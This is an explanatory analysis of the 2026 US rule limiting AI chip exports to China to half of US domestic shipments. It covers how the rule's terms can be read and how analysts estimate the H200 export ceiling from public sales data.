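# Verifying Export Volume Limits on AI Chips When US Domestic Shipments Are Undisclosed

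## The January 2026 rule and the undisclosed US sales figure

Since January 15, 2026, US export rules have required a company that wants to export certain AI chips to China to show that its exports are no more than half of its shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States. This is a ratio limit, an unusual form of export restriction that caps one quantity at a percentage of another. The US base is the quantity shipped to American customers for use in the country, and the export count is the quantity sent to China or Macau.

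If a company has shipped 400,000 units of a chip in the US, it may export up to 200,000. If it has actually shipped only 300,000, the limit is 150,000, and exporting 200,000 exceeds it by 50,000. Checking compliance therefore requires both the export and US shipment figures, but neither the chipmakers nor the government publishes the US figure.

### AI chips, export licences and total processing performance

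An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. This arithmetic is most of the work of training and running an AI model. The January rule mainly concerns the H200, which the American company Nvidia has sold since 2024 as part of its Hopper generation. The closest equivalent from Nvidia's rival AMD is the MI325X.

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled good to a particular recipient abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, grants or refuses licences for AI chips. Selling an H200 to a buyer in China without a licence is illegal, so such sales depend heavily on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise, which companies seldom try to do. Under case-by-case review,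 officials weigh the application on its merits and can still refuse it.

To sort chips into those that need a licence and those that do not, BIS uses a score, total processing performance or TPP. The score combines the number of operations a chip can do in a second with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add the result to a running total), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' data sheets already include that doubling, so TPP is the data-sheet speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's specifications for the standard H200 work out to about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip runs at half that speed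 on 16-bit numbers, so the score is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

The export rules use the H200's speed without sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the numbers that are zero. Nvidia's headline speed assumes sparsity and is twice as high. Using the headline speed gives a TPP of 31,664 and leads to the wrong conclusion that the H200 is too powerful for the January rule.

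TPP can also be added across chips, so a thousand H200s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. Applicants have had to use this unit for some time. In the regulations as of August 2026, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, BIS instructs applicants for AI chip licences to add up the TPP of every chip and enter the total in its online form.

### What BIS changed

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory. The change applies only if the end user is in China or Macau and the applicant meets a list of conditions.

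The H200, with a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second (GB/s), is well below both thresholds. The MI325X is only slightly below them, with a TPP of roughly 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, and BIS probably chose the TPP threshold of 21,000 with that chip in mind. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of around 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000 GB/s, so it remains under the presumption of denial.

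The ratio limit is one of nine conditions. Under the other eight, the exporter must report its US shipments and the chip's specifications, and show that the exports will neither delay American orders nor take factory capacity away from American users. It must rule out military and weapons uses and have an independent US laboratory test a sample from every shipment. It must also describe the buyer's customer screening and physical security, name any users in China or seven other listed places who will rent the chips over the internet, and vouch for the buyer's controls on that renting.

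The exporter meets most of these conditions by certification, a formal statement to BIS that puts the exporter at legal risk if it is false. An applicant may promise to file the certification later, as long as BIS receives it before the chips are exported. If the applicant does neither, BIS reviews the application under the presumption of denial. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) sorts the certifications into technical, business, end-user and US-market groups. The ratio limit belongs to the US-market group and is the only condition that sets a numerical limit on how many chips may be exported.

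Case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States. The presumption of denial still applies if a company ships the same chip to China directly from a factory abroad. Most Nvidia chips are made abroad, so an H200 bound for a Chinese data centre has to enter the United States first, go through the laboratory test and leave again. The legal analysis *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) points out that the chip would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on entry. The tariff took effect on the same day as the rule.

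The government's fee on the sales probably explains that coincidence. President Trump announced the sales in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. But the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the controls, prohibits charging fees for handling licence applications. The law firm ArentFox Schiff suggests, in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, that a tariff may let the government collect its share without breaking that prohibition. Routing the chips through the United States also brings in large numbers that nobody there will use, and an accurate US base for the ratio limit has to exclude them.

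BIS wrote in the rule that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding "the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States" and should protect American buyers' access to chip factories. A ratio fits that purpose better than a fixed quota because permitted exports grow only as American supply grows. It still fits only loosely, because the export count excludes Chinese-designed chips and American chips that Chinese companies rent in third countries.

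BIS gave the ratio limit little prominence. Its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), describes the protection of American supply, customer screening and the laboratory tests but omits the 50 percent figure, as does the summary at the head of the rule. BIS did not explain why it chose 50 percent. The Export Control Reform Act let it issue the rule without first inviting public comment, so companies and analysts had no public docket in which to debate the size of the US base.

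### Who sees the US figure

"Undisclosed" here means that the rule does not require the exporter or BIS to publish the US sales figure. The exporter must still give the government, with each application, the total number of units of the chip it has shipped to commercial customers in the United States for use there, along with evidence that its exports stay within the limit. The rule does not forbid the exporter from publishing the figure, so Nvidia could release its own H200 count.

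| Who | What they can see |
|---|---|
| The exporter | Its own shipments by product, date and direct customer; less about where a chip ends up after a server maker or reseller takes it |
| BIS and the agencies that review licences with it | The US unit count on the date of each application, the chip's specifications, and the exporter's evidence on the ratio |
| Congress | Nothing automatically under the rule; the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can request licence applications, on terms of confidentiality |
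| Outside analysts, competitors and Chinese buyers | The text of the rule, the chips' specifications, the companies' published revenue and what executives choose to say |

Even BIS receives US shipment figures only intermittently, because the rule requires exporters to report them when they apply for a licence but not monthly or quarterly between applications. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year across the industry, so it might receive a fairly continuous series for a popular chip in a busy year and almost nothing in a quiet one. BIS has also committed to "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks fit, but it has not named any.

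The public lacks even the US sales figure against which BIS measures exports to China. Nvidia reports revenue in dollars for broad product groups, and a total for all data-centre products does not show how many H200s went to American customers. An outsider can read the limit, look up the chip's TPP and sometimes learn roughly how much Nvidia has sold to China, but still cannot check whether those sales are within the limit.

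### From the announcement to the halt

The arrangement went from announcement to standstill in less than a year.

- December 8, 2025: Trump announces that the United States will allow sales of the H200 and similar chips to approved customers in China.
- January 13, 2026: BIS releases the rule.
- January 15, 2026: The rule appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and takes effect together with the 25 percent tariff.
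- May 31, 2026: BIS issues guidance on Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. As Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains, these subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are. The January rule did nothing to ease their position, since it kept the presumption of denial for them.
- October 25, 2026: Nvidia's financial quarter ends, with $2.4 billion in sales of licensed Hopper products to China.
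- November 15, 2026: BIS announces a further rule, on remote access to chips.
- November 17, 2026: Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, tells investors that the company is "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. According to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect.

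Nvidia's decision to halt shipments did not change the law. If Nvidia resumes them or AMD applies to sell the MI325X, the exporter will again need a US sales figure.

### The November 2026 interim rule

The remote-access rule, issued two days after Nvidia's announcement, amends the same body of regulations and could in principle have rewritten the ratio limit. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the agency takes comments until January 19, 2027. A Chinese company that cannot buy enough advanced chips can rent them from a data centre in another country, and BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop such arrangements from circumventing the existing controls on physical exports.

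Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the rule's main changes. Exporters now need a licence when they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, equivalent to about 758 H200s. BIS also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer is American-owned, and narrowed the ways chip factories can show that a customer's design falls outside the controls. It rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that it had never enforced.

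Unlike the ratio limit, the 12 million threshold is a fixed amount, so applying it doesn't require US sales figures. A data centre operator can work out its position from its own records, and an inspector who counts the chips and knows who rents them can check the answer.

Morrison Foerster's list does not include a change to the 50 percent condition, and neither does the summary or opening explanation of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is weaker evidence than it seems, because BIS also left the condition out of its summary of the January rule that created it. The new rule also amends parts 742 and 748 of the export regulations, which contain the January policy and its conditions.

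But both amendments have other explanations. Part 742 had to change to add the five new countries. Part 748 contained instructions about national TPP allocations, which were part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so rescinding that rule would be enough reason to edit it. Ending the ratio limit would also have substantially eased restrictions on China in a rule that otherwise tightens controls, and a law firm writing for chip exporters would have had good reason to report it.

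The 50 percent condition is probably still in force and unchanged as of early December 2026. This is inferred from the absence of any reported change and has not been confirmed. The version of paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) of supplement no. 2 to part 748 that applies from November 19 would settle the question.

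## Deciding what counts as a US shipment and as an export

In the online regulations of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the ratio limit is a single sentence of 110 words, paragraph (dd)(1)(iii) of supplement no. 2 to part 748. As of late August 2026 BIS had issued no correction to the rule, even for the misprint "integrate circuits" in that sentence. Its main phrases are:

- "for the AI commodities described in the license application": the exporter works out the ratio for the chips it wants to export, and leaves out the rest of its products.
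- "exported to China or Macau": this is the export count. China includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, as Morrison Foerster notes. BIS uses a separate word, "reexport", for shipments to China from other countries, so a chip that travels there from a warehouse in Malaysia is probably outside the count.
- "will be no more than 50 percent": exactly half is allowed, and the future tense takes in shipments that the exporter has yet to make.
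- "shipped to customers in the United States for end-use in the United States": this is the US base. A chip has to pass two tests, one for where the customer is and one for where the chip will be used.
- "from when such circuits started shipping": the base begins with the first commercial US shipment and ends at the time of the licence application.

As a formula:

(TPP exported to China and Macau) ÷ (TPP shipped to customers in the United States for use there) ≤ 0.5

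The ratio of exports to US shipments is easy to calculate once somebody has decided which chips go into each total. If every chip has the same TPP, the TPP cancels out. With 700,000 H200s exported and 1,400,000 shipped to American customers, the ratio is (700,000 × 15,832) ÷ (1,400,000 × 15,832), or 0.5.

### One sales record, five ceilings

Suppose a chipmaker has sold 2,000,000 units of one chip worldwide. Companies headquartered in the United States bought 1,700,000 of them. The chipmaker delivered 1,500,000 to US addresses, including 200,000 in the last year. Of the chips delivered to US addresses, 1,400,000 are still in use in the country.

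| Definition of the US base | US base | Export ceiling | Fit with the regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sales worldwide | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | None; it ignores both US tests |
| Sales to US-headquartered buyers | 1,700,000 | 850,000 | Poor; it includes chips that American companies installed abroad |
| Deliveries to US addresses | 1,500,000 | 750,000 | Close, but it includes chips that customers sent on to other countries |
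| Chips still in use in the US | 1,400,000 | 700,000 | Poor; it leaves out chips that American customers used and then retired |
| US deliveries in the last year | 200,000 | 100,000 | None; the base goes back to the first commercial US shipment |

The highest export ceiling is ten times the lowest, and the choice between even the more plausible definitions can determine whether an exporter complies. An exporter that has sent 800,000 chips to China needs a US base of at least 1,600,000 chips, its break-even base, to stay within the limit. It complies if sales to US-headquartered buyers count, but is 50,000 chips over the limit if only deliveries to US addresses count.

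### Units, computing power and the "same" chip

In the rule's preamble, which explains the binding text, BIS described the limit as 50 percent of "the total product shipped" to customers for US use. The binding text uses TPP instead, and it governs where the two conflict. They can conflict only when the calculation includes chips with different TPP scores.

Nvidia sells the H200 as a module with a TPP of 15,832 and a peak power of 700 watts, and as a plug-in card with a TPP of about 13,360 and a peak power of 600 watts. Suppose American customers have received 1,200,000 modules and 200,000 cards, and Chinese buyers want only cards. If the module and the card are different commodities, the exporter may send 100,000 cards. If they are the same commodity, the limit is 700,000 cards if BIS counts units, or about 811,000 if it counts TPP, because a card has a lower TPP than a module.

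In this example, choosing between units and TPP makes a difference of 111,000 cards, while treating the two forms as one commodity makes a difference of at least 600,000. BIS identifies a commodity by five specifications: TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of the chip's connections to other devices), the capacity of the memory packaged with the chip, and peak power. TPP alone would not be enough to tell commodities apart, since Nvidia's older H100 has the same TPP as the H200 but less memory and lower memory bandwidth. If the chipmaker in the example had also shipped 1,600,000 units of such an older chip to American customers, counting the two chips as one commodity would raise its export ceiling from 750,000 to 1,550,000.

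BIS gave no tolerance for any of the five. Under a strict reading, a change of a few watts would create a new commodity with a US base of zero, so the exporter could send none of it to China. But paragraph (dd)(1)(i) requires the applicant to explain "any changes to the specifications for this model" since its launch, which only makes sense if a model can change and remain the same model. A small adjustment to the power limit therefore probably does not create a new commodity. The module and the card are a harder case, because they differ in both power and TPP.

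A strict definition would prevent a company from designing a weaker variant for China and using American sales of the full version to justify exporting it. BIS wrote in the rule's summary that a chip must have been commercially available in the United States when the rule came out, which would exclude such new designs, but paragraph (dd) does not repeat the requirement.

### Past shipments and future exports

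The US base counts only chips shipped up to the application date, even though the exports happen later. Suppose a chipmaker applies on March 1 with a base of 1,500,000 and ships another 100,000 chips to American customers by September. The ceiling for that licence remains 750,000, and the chipmaker has to apply again to get 800,000. Filing the certification late does not raise the ceiling, because the base still ends on March 1, but it does allow BIS to approve a licence before it has the evidence on the ratio.

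BIS set no dates for the export count, so it is unclear whether exports under earlier licences belong in it. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as covering chips exported "under the license", and ArentFox Schiff similarly refers to chips "to be exported". If each licence is counted separately, a chipmaker facing a ceiling of 750,000 chips could export 1,000,000 under ten licences for 100,000 each, because each licence would be below the ceiling.

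The wording supports reading the limit as a running total. BIS used the phrase "authorized by this license" for exports in paragraph (dd)(1)(ii), on American supply, but not in the ratio limit in the next paragraph. The preamble also refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau". Moreover, a per-license limit would restrict little, because an exporter could escape it by splitting its applications.

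Unused approvals are a further gap. House committee records list licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips with the note "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A chip in that position is not yet an export. If the chipmaker in the example holds unused approvals for 500,000 chips and applies for 500,000 more, each half fits under 750,000, and together they exceed it by 250,000. BIS can be sure that the ratio "will be" within the limit only if it applies a fuller test:

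earlier exports + unused approvals + new application ≤ 0.5 × US base

On that test the chipmaker's headroom, the part of the allowance still free, is 250,000 chips.

The regulation is much clearer about the counting period. It uses a cumulative total from the first commercial US shipment rather than a rolling year. This helps sellers of ageing chips, because a limit based on the past year's US shipments would fall towards zero as American buyers moved to newer products. The cumulative limit never falls, and the exporter may use all of it at once. With steady US shipments of 200,000 a year, an annual limit would take seven and a half years to release the 750,000 chips that the cumulative limit allows immediately.

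### One seller or all of them

BIS did not specify whose US shipments count. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the US volume as what "the exporter has shipped", and Flanagan's group also counts from when the exporter began selling the chip in the United States. The regulation contains neither phrase. This matters little for Nvidia, since every H200 starts with Nvidia, but it could matter for distributors and server makers, which may also want licences.

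A distributor that has sold 20,000 chips to American users could export 10,000 based on its own sales. If it could instead count the whole market's 1,500,000 chips, it could export 750,000, and so could every other applicant unless BIS also added all their exports together. If BIS did that, each applicant would have to certify a ratio that depends on its competitors' exports, which it cannot see. Counting each exporter separately is more workable, although the text does not require it.

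Counting every shipment to a US customer for use in the United States can count the same chip more than once, because chips often change hands several times. Suppose the chipmaker sells a chip to a server maker in Texas, which sells the finished server to a cloud company in Virginia. Both sales meet the definition, so both sellers could include the chip in their US bases. Each would then gain the right to export half a chip, and together they could export one chip to China for the one used in Virginia. If this happened across the market, the 50 percent limit would become a 100 percent limit. BIS could prevent this by counting only the sale to the company that will run the chip. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) raised the possibility that BIS would clarify the position of resellers.

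### Where the customer is

An American cloud company orders 10,000 chips through its Irish subsidiary. The chipmaker delivers them to a server maker in Taiwan, which builds the servers and sends 6,000 of the chips to Virginia and 4,000 to Finland. How many belong in the US base?

- By the buyer's headquarters: 10,000.
- By billing address: none.
- By the chipmaker's delivery address: none.
- By place of use: 6,000.

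Headquarters is the easiest of these to rule out. BIS wrote a headquarters test elsewhere in the same rule, for companies with Chinese parent companies, but in the ratio limit it wrote "in the United States". The chips in Finland therefore don't count as US shipments, even though an American company owns them, while chips in a Japanese company's data centre in Texas do.

The 6,000 chips in Virginia are clearly for American use, but they were "shipped" to a customer in the United States only if the server maker's delivery counts, not just the chipmaker's. The sentence does not name the shipper, so the server maker's delivery can reasonably count, and excluding it would leave out many chips that Americans use. If it does count, however, the chipmaker needs another company's records to calculate its own ratio.

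On the Chinese side, the count depends on where the chips go. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that most of each Chinese buyer's US-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. The export count includes chips that a buyer installs in Hong Kong or Macau but not chips that the same buyer installs in Singapore, although BIS would review their export under the presumption of denial.

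The words "for end-use in the United States" also exclude chips that enter the country only for the laboratory test. If *U* is the number of chips shipped for American use and *E* the number exported to China, counting the tested chips in the base would change the limit to:

*E* ≤ 0.5 × (*U* + *E*), which simplifies to *E* ≤ *U*

Each batch sent to China would enlarge the base for the next application, so over many applications the ceiling would approach 1,500,000 instead of 750,000. ArentFox Schiff paraphrases the unit count as chips "shipped to the United States" for use there, which blurs the difference between importing a chip and delivering it to a customer.

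The 25 percent tariff has more concrete tests of American use. Mayer Brown lists the exempt purposes, which include research, public-sector applications and use in US data centres. The tariff's annex defines a US data centre as one with more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. BIS did not adopt these categories for the ratio limit, and they would fit it badly. A chip in a 20-megawatt data centre in Ohio is in use in the United States, even though the data centre is too small to meet the annex's definition.

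A smaller question is whether sales to government buyers count. Under paragraph (dd)(1)(i), the applicant reports units shipped to "commercial customers", but the base for the ratio in (dd)(1)(iii) covers "customers". If "commercial" excludes public bodies, 50,000 chips sold to national laboratories would be included in the ratio but not in the reported units, and BIS could not check the ratio by multiplying the reported units by the chip's TPP. Flanagan's group uses the phrase "shipped commercially", which would include sales to a government laboratory and exclude free samples. That is probably closer to what BIS meant. Neither count includes chips that the chipmaker installs in its own data centres, because it is not its own customer.

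### Returned, retired and rented chips

In the sales record above, 100,000 chips reached US addresses and are no longer in use there. Suppose 40,000 wore out, 30,000 went abroad inside servers that American manufacturers built for foreign buyers, and 30,000 were returned to the chipmaker for a refund.

The 40,000 stay in the base because the chipmaker shipped them for American use and the regulation does not require them to keep running. Chips that an American company uses for two years and then sells abroad also stay in. The 30,000 in exported servers are excluded because they were never meant for American use. BIS did not address refunds. Under a literal reading, a returned chip still counts as shipped, but it should be removed from the base. Otherwise, the chipmaker could sell it to a second American customer and count it twice. With refunded chips removed, the base is 1,440,000 and the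 ceiling is 720,000. If they stay in, the ceiling is 735,000. Neither figure matches any row of the table.

Replacements for failed chips cause a similar problem in the export count. If 5 percent of 700,000 exported chips fail and the chipmaker sends replacements, it has exported another 35,000, although China has no more working chips than before the failures. The regulation has no exception for replacements, so under a literal reading the count is 735,000.

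Rented chips are the hardest case. A company in Shanghai might rent 10,000 chips in a Virginia data centre. Under BIS's long-standing policy, as Morgan Lewis describes it, remote access to a cloud service is not by itself an export. On that view, the chips are used in Virginia and count toward the US base, which raises the limit on exports to China by 5,000. Yet in paragraph (dd)(1)(vi) BIS calls the people who rent chips "remote end users", and a chip with an end user in Shanghai is not obviously for American end use.

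Physical location is still the better test because the base depends on a chip's purpose when it ships, and a rented chip can serve customers in several countries on the same day.

### How lawyers and analysts read the clause

Mortlock, Mosman and colleagues (2026), in *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, call statistics on US customers a relatively novel feature of export licensing, so exporters have little past practice to follow. Most law firms that summarised the rule, including Baker McKenzie, follow the regulation and measure the limit in TPP, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026) follows the preamble and refers to shipments. Morgan Lewis, citing BIS guidance, tells clients that the limit may be measured in units or performance, though the regulation gives only TPP.

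Two think tanks count US purchases over different periods. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), counts all past US purchases of each chip and infers the US share from where computing power is located. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses one year's US sales and pools the H200 with the MI325X. Its ceiling of about 890,000 chips is the same as the CNAS total for the two chips, so IAPS may have described a cumulative estimate as an annual one.

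| Source | Measure | Exports counted | US shipments counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker McKenzie | TPP | The product, to China and Macau | The same product, for US end use |
| Flanagan and colleagues | TPP | Those under the licence | Identical chips, since the exporter's first commercial US shipment |
| ArentFox Schiff | TPP | Those still to be exported | To customers in the US for US end use |
| Mayer Brown | TPP | To China and Macau | To US customers for US end use |
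| Mortlock and colleagues | TPP | To China and Macau | To customers with a US end use |
| Morgan Lewis | Units or performance | All shipments of the chip to China and Macau | The exporter's own, to US customers for US end use |
| Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg | Shipments | All shipments to China and Macau | To customers for US end use |
| CNAS | Chips | Total shipments to China | All past purchases of each chip for US use |
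| IAPS | Chips | Exports to China | One year's US sales of both chips |

Some of these differences are probably shorthand. Mayer Brown's "less than 50 percent", for instance, would forbid an exporter from reaching exactly half, which the regulation allows. But the difference between exports under one licence and all exports to China could amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, and a company relying on the narrower count would take a legal risk.

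Even with an agreed definition, exports could exceed 50 percent. An applicant above that limit faces the presumption of denial, but CNAS points out that the administration could still approve the exports.

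## Estimating US shipments from public information

To estimate the US base for the H200 from outside, an analyst needs two numbers: how many H200s Nvidia has sold, and what share of them went to customers in the United States for use there. Half of their product is the export ceiling:

export ceiling = 0.5 × H200s sold × US share

Nvidia publishes neither its H200 unit sales nor the US share of them. Analysts have put sales at about 2 million and the US share at 75 to 100 percent, which gives ceilings between roughly 790,000 and 1 million chips. The uncertainty is wider than that range, mainly because nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of its Hopper chips were H200s.

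### Three ceilings from one sales figure

CNAS published its calculation on January 16, 2026, the day after the rule took effect. It has four steps:

1. Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper chips by the end of 2025. This figure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI chip sales.
2. About 2 million of them were H200s and the rest H100s, since the H200 did not come into commercial use until the second quarter of 2024.
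3. About 85 percent of the H200s went to users in the United States, which makes a US base of 1.7 million.
4. Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.

Adding AMD's MI325X brings the total to the computing power of about 890,000 H200s.

Two months later, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published a similar calculation in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). It starts from the same 4.3 million Hoppers and counts roughly half of them as H200s, but assumes a US share of 75 percent. McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats all 2 million H200s as US sales and puts the ceiling at about 1 million.

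| Estimate | H200s sold | US share | US base | Export ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2.0 million | 85% | 1.7 million | 850,000 |
| IFP | About 2.1 million | 75% | About 1.6 million | 787,500 |
| McGuire (CFR) | About 2 million | 100% | About 2 million | About 1 million |

McGuire's estimate of the US share is too high. He says Nvidia probably sold 2 million H100s to the United States in addition to 2 million H200s, for a total of 4 million Hoppers. In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave the same figure for Hopper sales to the whole world outside China. Both figures can be right only if Europe, Japan and the Gulf states bought none. A ceiling of 1 million is therefore better read as the most that 2 million H200s could support.

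That the three estimates are close is weak evidence that they are right. CNAS and IFP both rely on Epoch AI's sales total, so an error in that total would shift both estimates together. McGuire attributes his figure of 2 million to unnamed analysts.

### Turning revenue into chips

Epoch AI starts with the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter for data-centre computing products. It splits this revenue among chip generations, using what Nvidia's executives said on earnings calls, and then divides each part by an average price taken from press and analyst reports.

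A simplified estimate for one year shows how much the result depends on the assumed price. Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, was $102.3 billion. If 80 percent of it came from H100s and H200s at $28,200 each, Nvidia sold about 2.9 million of them. Epoch AI considers average prices from $25,000 to $32,000 plausible for 2024, which would put the number sold between 3.3 million at the lowest price and 2.6 million at the highest.

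The revenue figure also covers more than chips, because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than its chips alone. Most buyers get their servers from other manufacturers, so the effect on Nvidia's total is much smaller. Epoch AI also assigns no revenue to the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip from the same period, so any L40 sales are counted as Hopper sales.

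Epoch AI's estimate of total Hopper sales is probably sound, but mostly because Huang disclosed the total. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers for $100 billion through October 2025, excluding China, and Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million for the same period. The two figures are not independent. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a bug that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. Fixing the bug raised the estimate above what Nvidia had apparently sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged.

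Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is a better test of the method. Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, about 15 percent below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives 90 percent confidence intervals that, across the whole database, mostly run from about two-thirds of the middle estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. For an estimate of 2 million H200s, that range would be about 1.3 million to 3 million. Epoch AI is more confident in its Nvidia figures than in those for any other company.

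Its counting method fits the January rule fairly well. It is meant to count chips when the buyer receives them, even if they are not yet running, and it does not subtract retired chips. The rule also counts shipments and keeps retired chips in the base.

### Separating the H200 from the H100

Epoch AI's method treats the H100 and H200 as one product, because Nvidia has never reported them separately. CNAS's figure of 2 million H200s is therefore a guess about how to divide the total. IFP made nearly the same guess on slightly different grounds, placing the start of mass H200 shipments around the third quarter of 2024.

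The timing matters because Hopper sales peaked in that quarter. IFP gives combined H100 and H200 sales of 791,000 for the third quarter of 2024, 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Assuming that H200s made up 70 percent of sales in the peak quarter, instead of 30 percent, raises the estimate of total H200 sales by 316,000. At least one analyst expected H200s to be the majority of Hopper sales from the second half of 2024, but Nvidia has not confirmed this.

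A range of 1.5 million to 2.5 million H200s is reasonable. It corresponds to 35 to 58 percent of the 4.3 million Hoppers.

The split between the H100 and H200 matters only because the limit applies to each commodity separately. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200 and also falls below the rule's thresholds, so moving 100,000 chips from one estimate to the other changes the ceiling for each chip but not the combined total. The revenue method also cannot separate the H200 module from the plug-in card, which may be a separate commodity.

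### Where the 85 percent comes from

CNAS took its US share from an Epoch AI report on AI supercomputers, the large clusters of chips that companies and governments use to train and run AI models. As of early 2025, that report put 74.4 percent of the world's computing power in the United States and 11.5 percent in other countries outside China. Leaving China out, the US share is:

74.4 ÷ (74.4 + 11.5) = 86.6 percent

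CNAS rounded this to about 85 percent, which lowers the ceiling by some 16,000 chips.

CNAS was right to leave China out, because the 4.3 million Hoppers do not include the weaker versions that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. IFP's 75 percent is close to the US share of the world including China. It may not come from that share, since IFP bases it on its own earlier reports and historical trends. But if it is a worldwide share, it is too low for a sales total that excludes China. Using 86.6 percent instead would raise IFP's ceiling from 787,500 to about 909,000.

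Even with the right denominator, the survey is an indirect measure of where H200s went. It covers AI supercomputers with all types of chips, including chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. If those chips are more concentrated in the United States than Nvidia's are, 85 percent is too high for the H200. The survey also measures computing power, so a newer chip counts for more than an H200, and it provides little information about H200s in small installations. It dates from early 2025, when Nvidia was still delivering H200s.

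Data on who owns the chips do not show how many were shipped to the United States. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. All five are American, but they also have data centres abroad, and many other companies run chips in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns a significant minority of computing power to unidentified "Other" owners, whose chips are even harder to locate.

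### What Nvidia and AMD report by country

Both companies must break down their revenue by country, which at first looks like a more direct way to find the US share. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures for the two fiscal years in which it sold most of its H200s:

| Headquarters of the direct customer | Year to January 2025 | Year to January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $77.5 billion | $149.6 billion |
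| Taiwan | $23.6 billion | $42.3 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $25.0 billion | $19.7 billion |
| Other | $4.4 billion | $4.3 billion |

Excluding China, American customers account for 73 percent of revenue in the earlier year and 76 percent in the later one. But the table shows where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters, and Nvidia warns that the end customer and the delivery address may be elsewhere. Nvidia began reporting revenue by customer headquarters in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 and recalculated the earlier years, so figures from its older reports are not comparable.

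The headquarters method can make the US share too high or too low. An American cloud company's chips in Finland count as US revenue. So do chips that Dell or Supermicro, both American server makers, buy from Nvidia and sell to a bank in Germany. This probably explains why "Other", which includes all of Europe, Japan and the Gulf, is only 2 percent of revenue in the later year. The US share comes out too low when a Taiwanese manufacturer builds servers for a data centre in Virginia, because Nvidia records that revenue under Taiwan.

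One clue to the size of this last effect is Nvidia's estimate that 76 percent of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in fiscal 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. Adding that portion to the American revenue raises the US share outside China from 76 to about 93 percent. This is too high because the portion includes some revenue for European customers, which Nvidia does not report separately.

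These shares also cover everything Nvidia sells, including gaming cards and networking equipment, and most of its chip revenue in the later year came from Blackwell. Price differences introduce a smaller error. The largest American buyers pay less per chip than the average customer, according to Epoch AI, so their share of the chips is somewhat larger than their share of the revenue.

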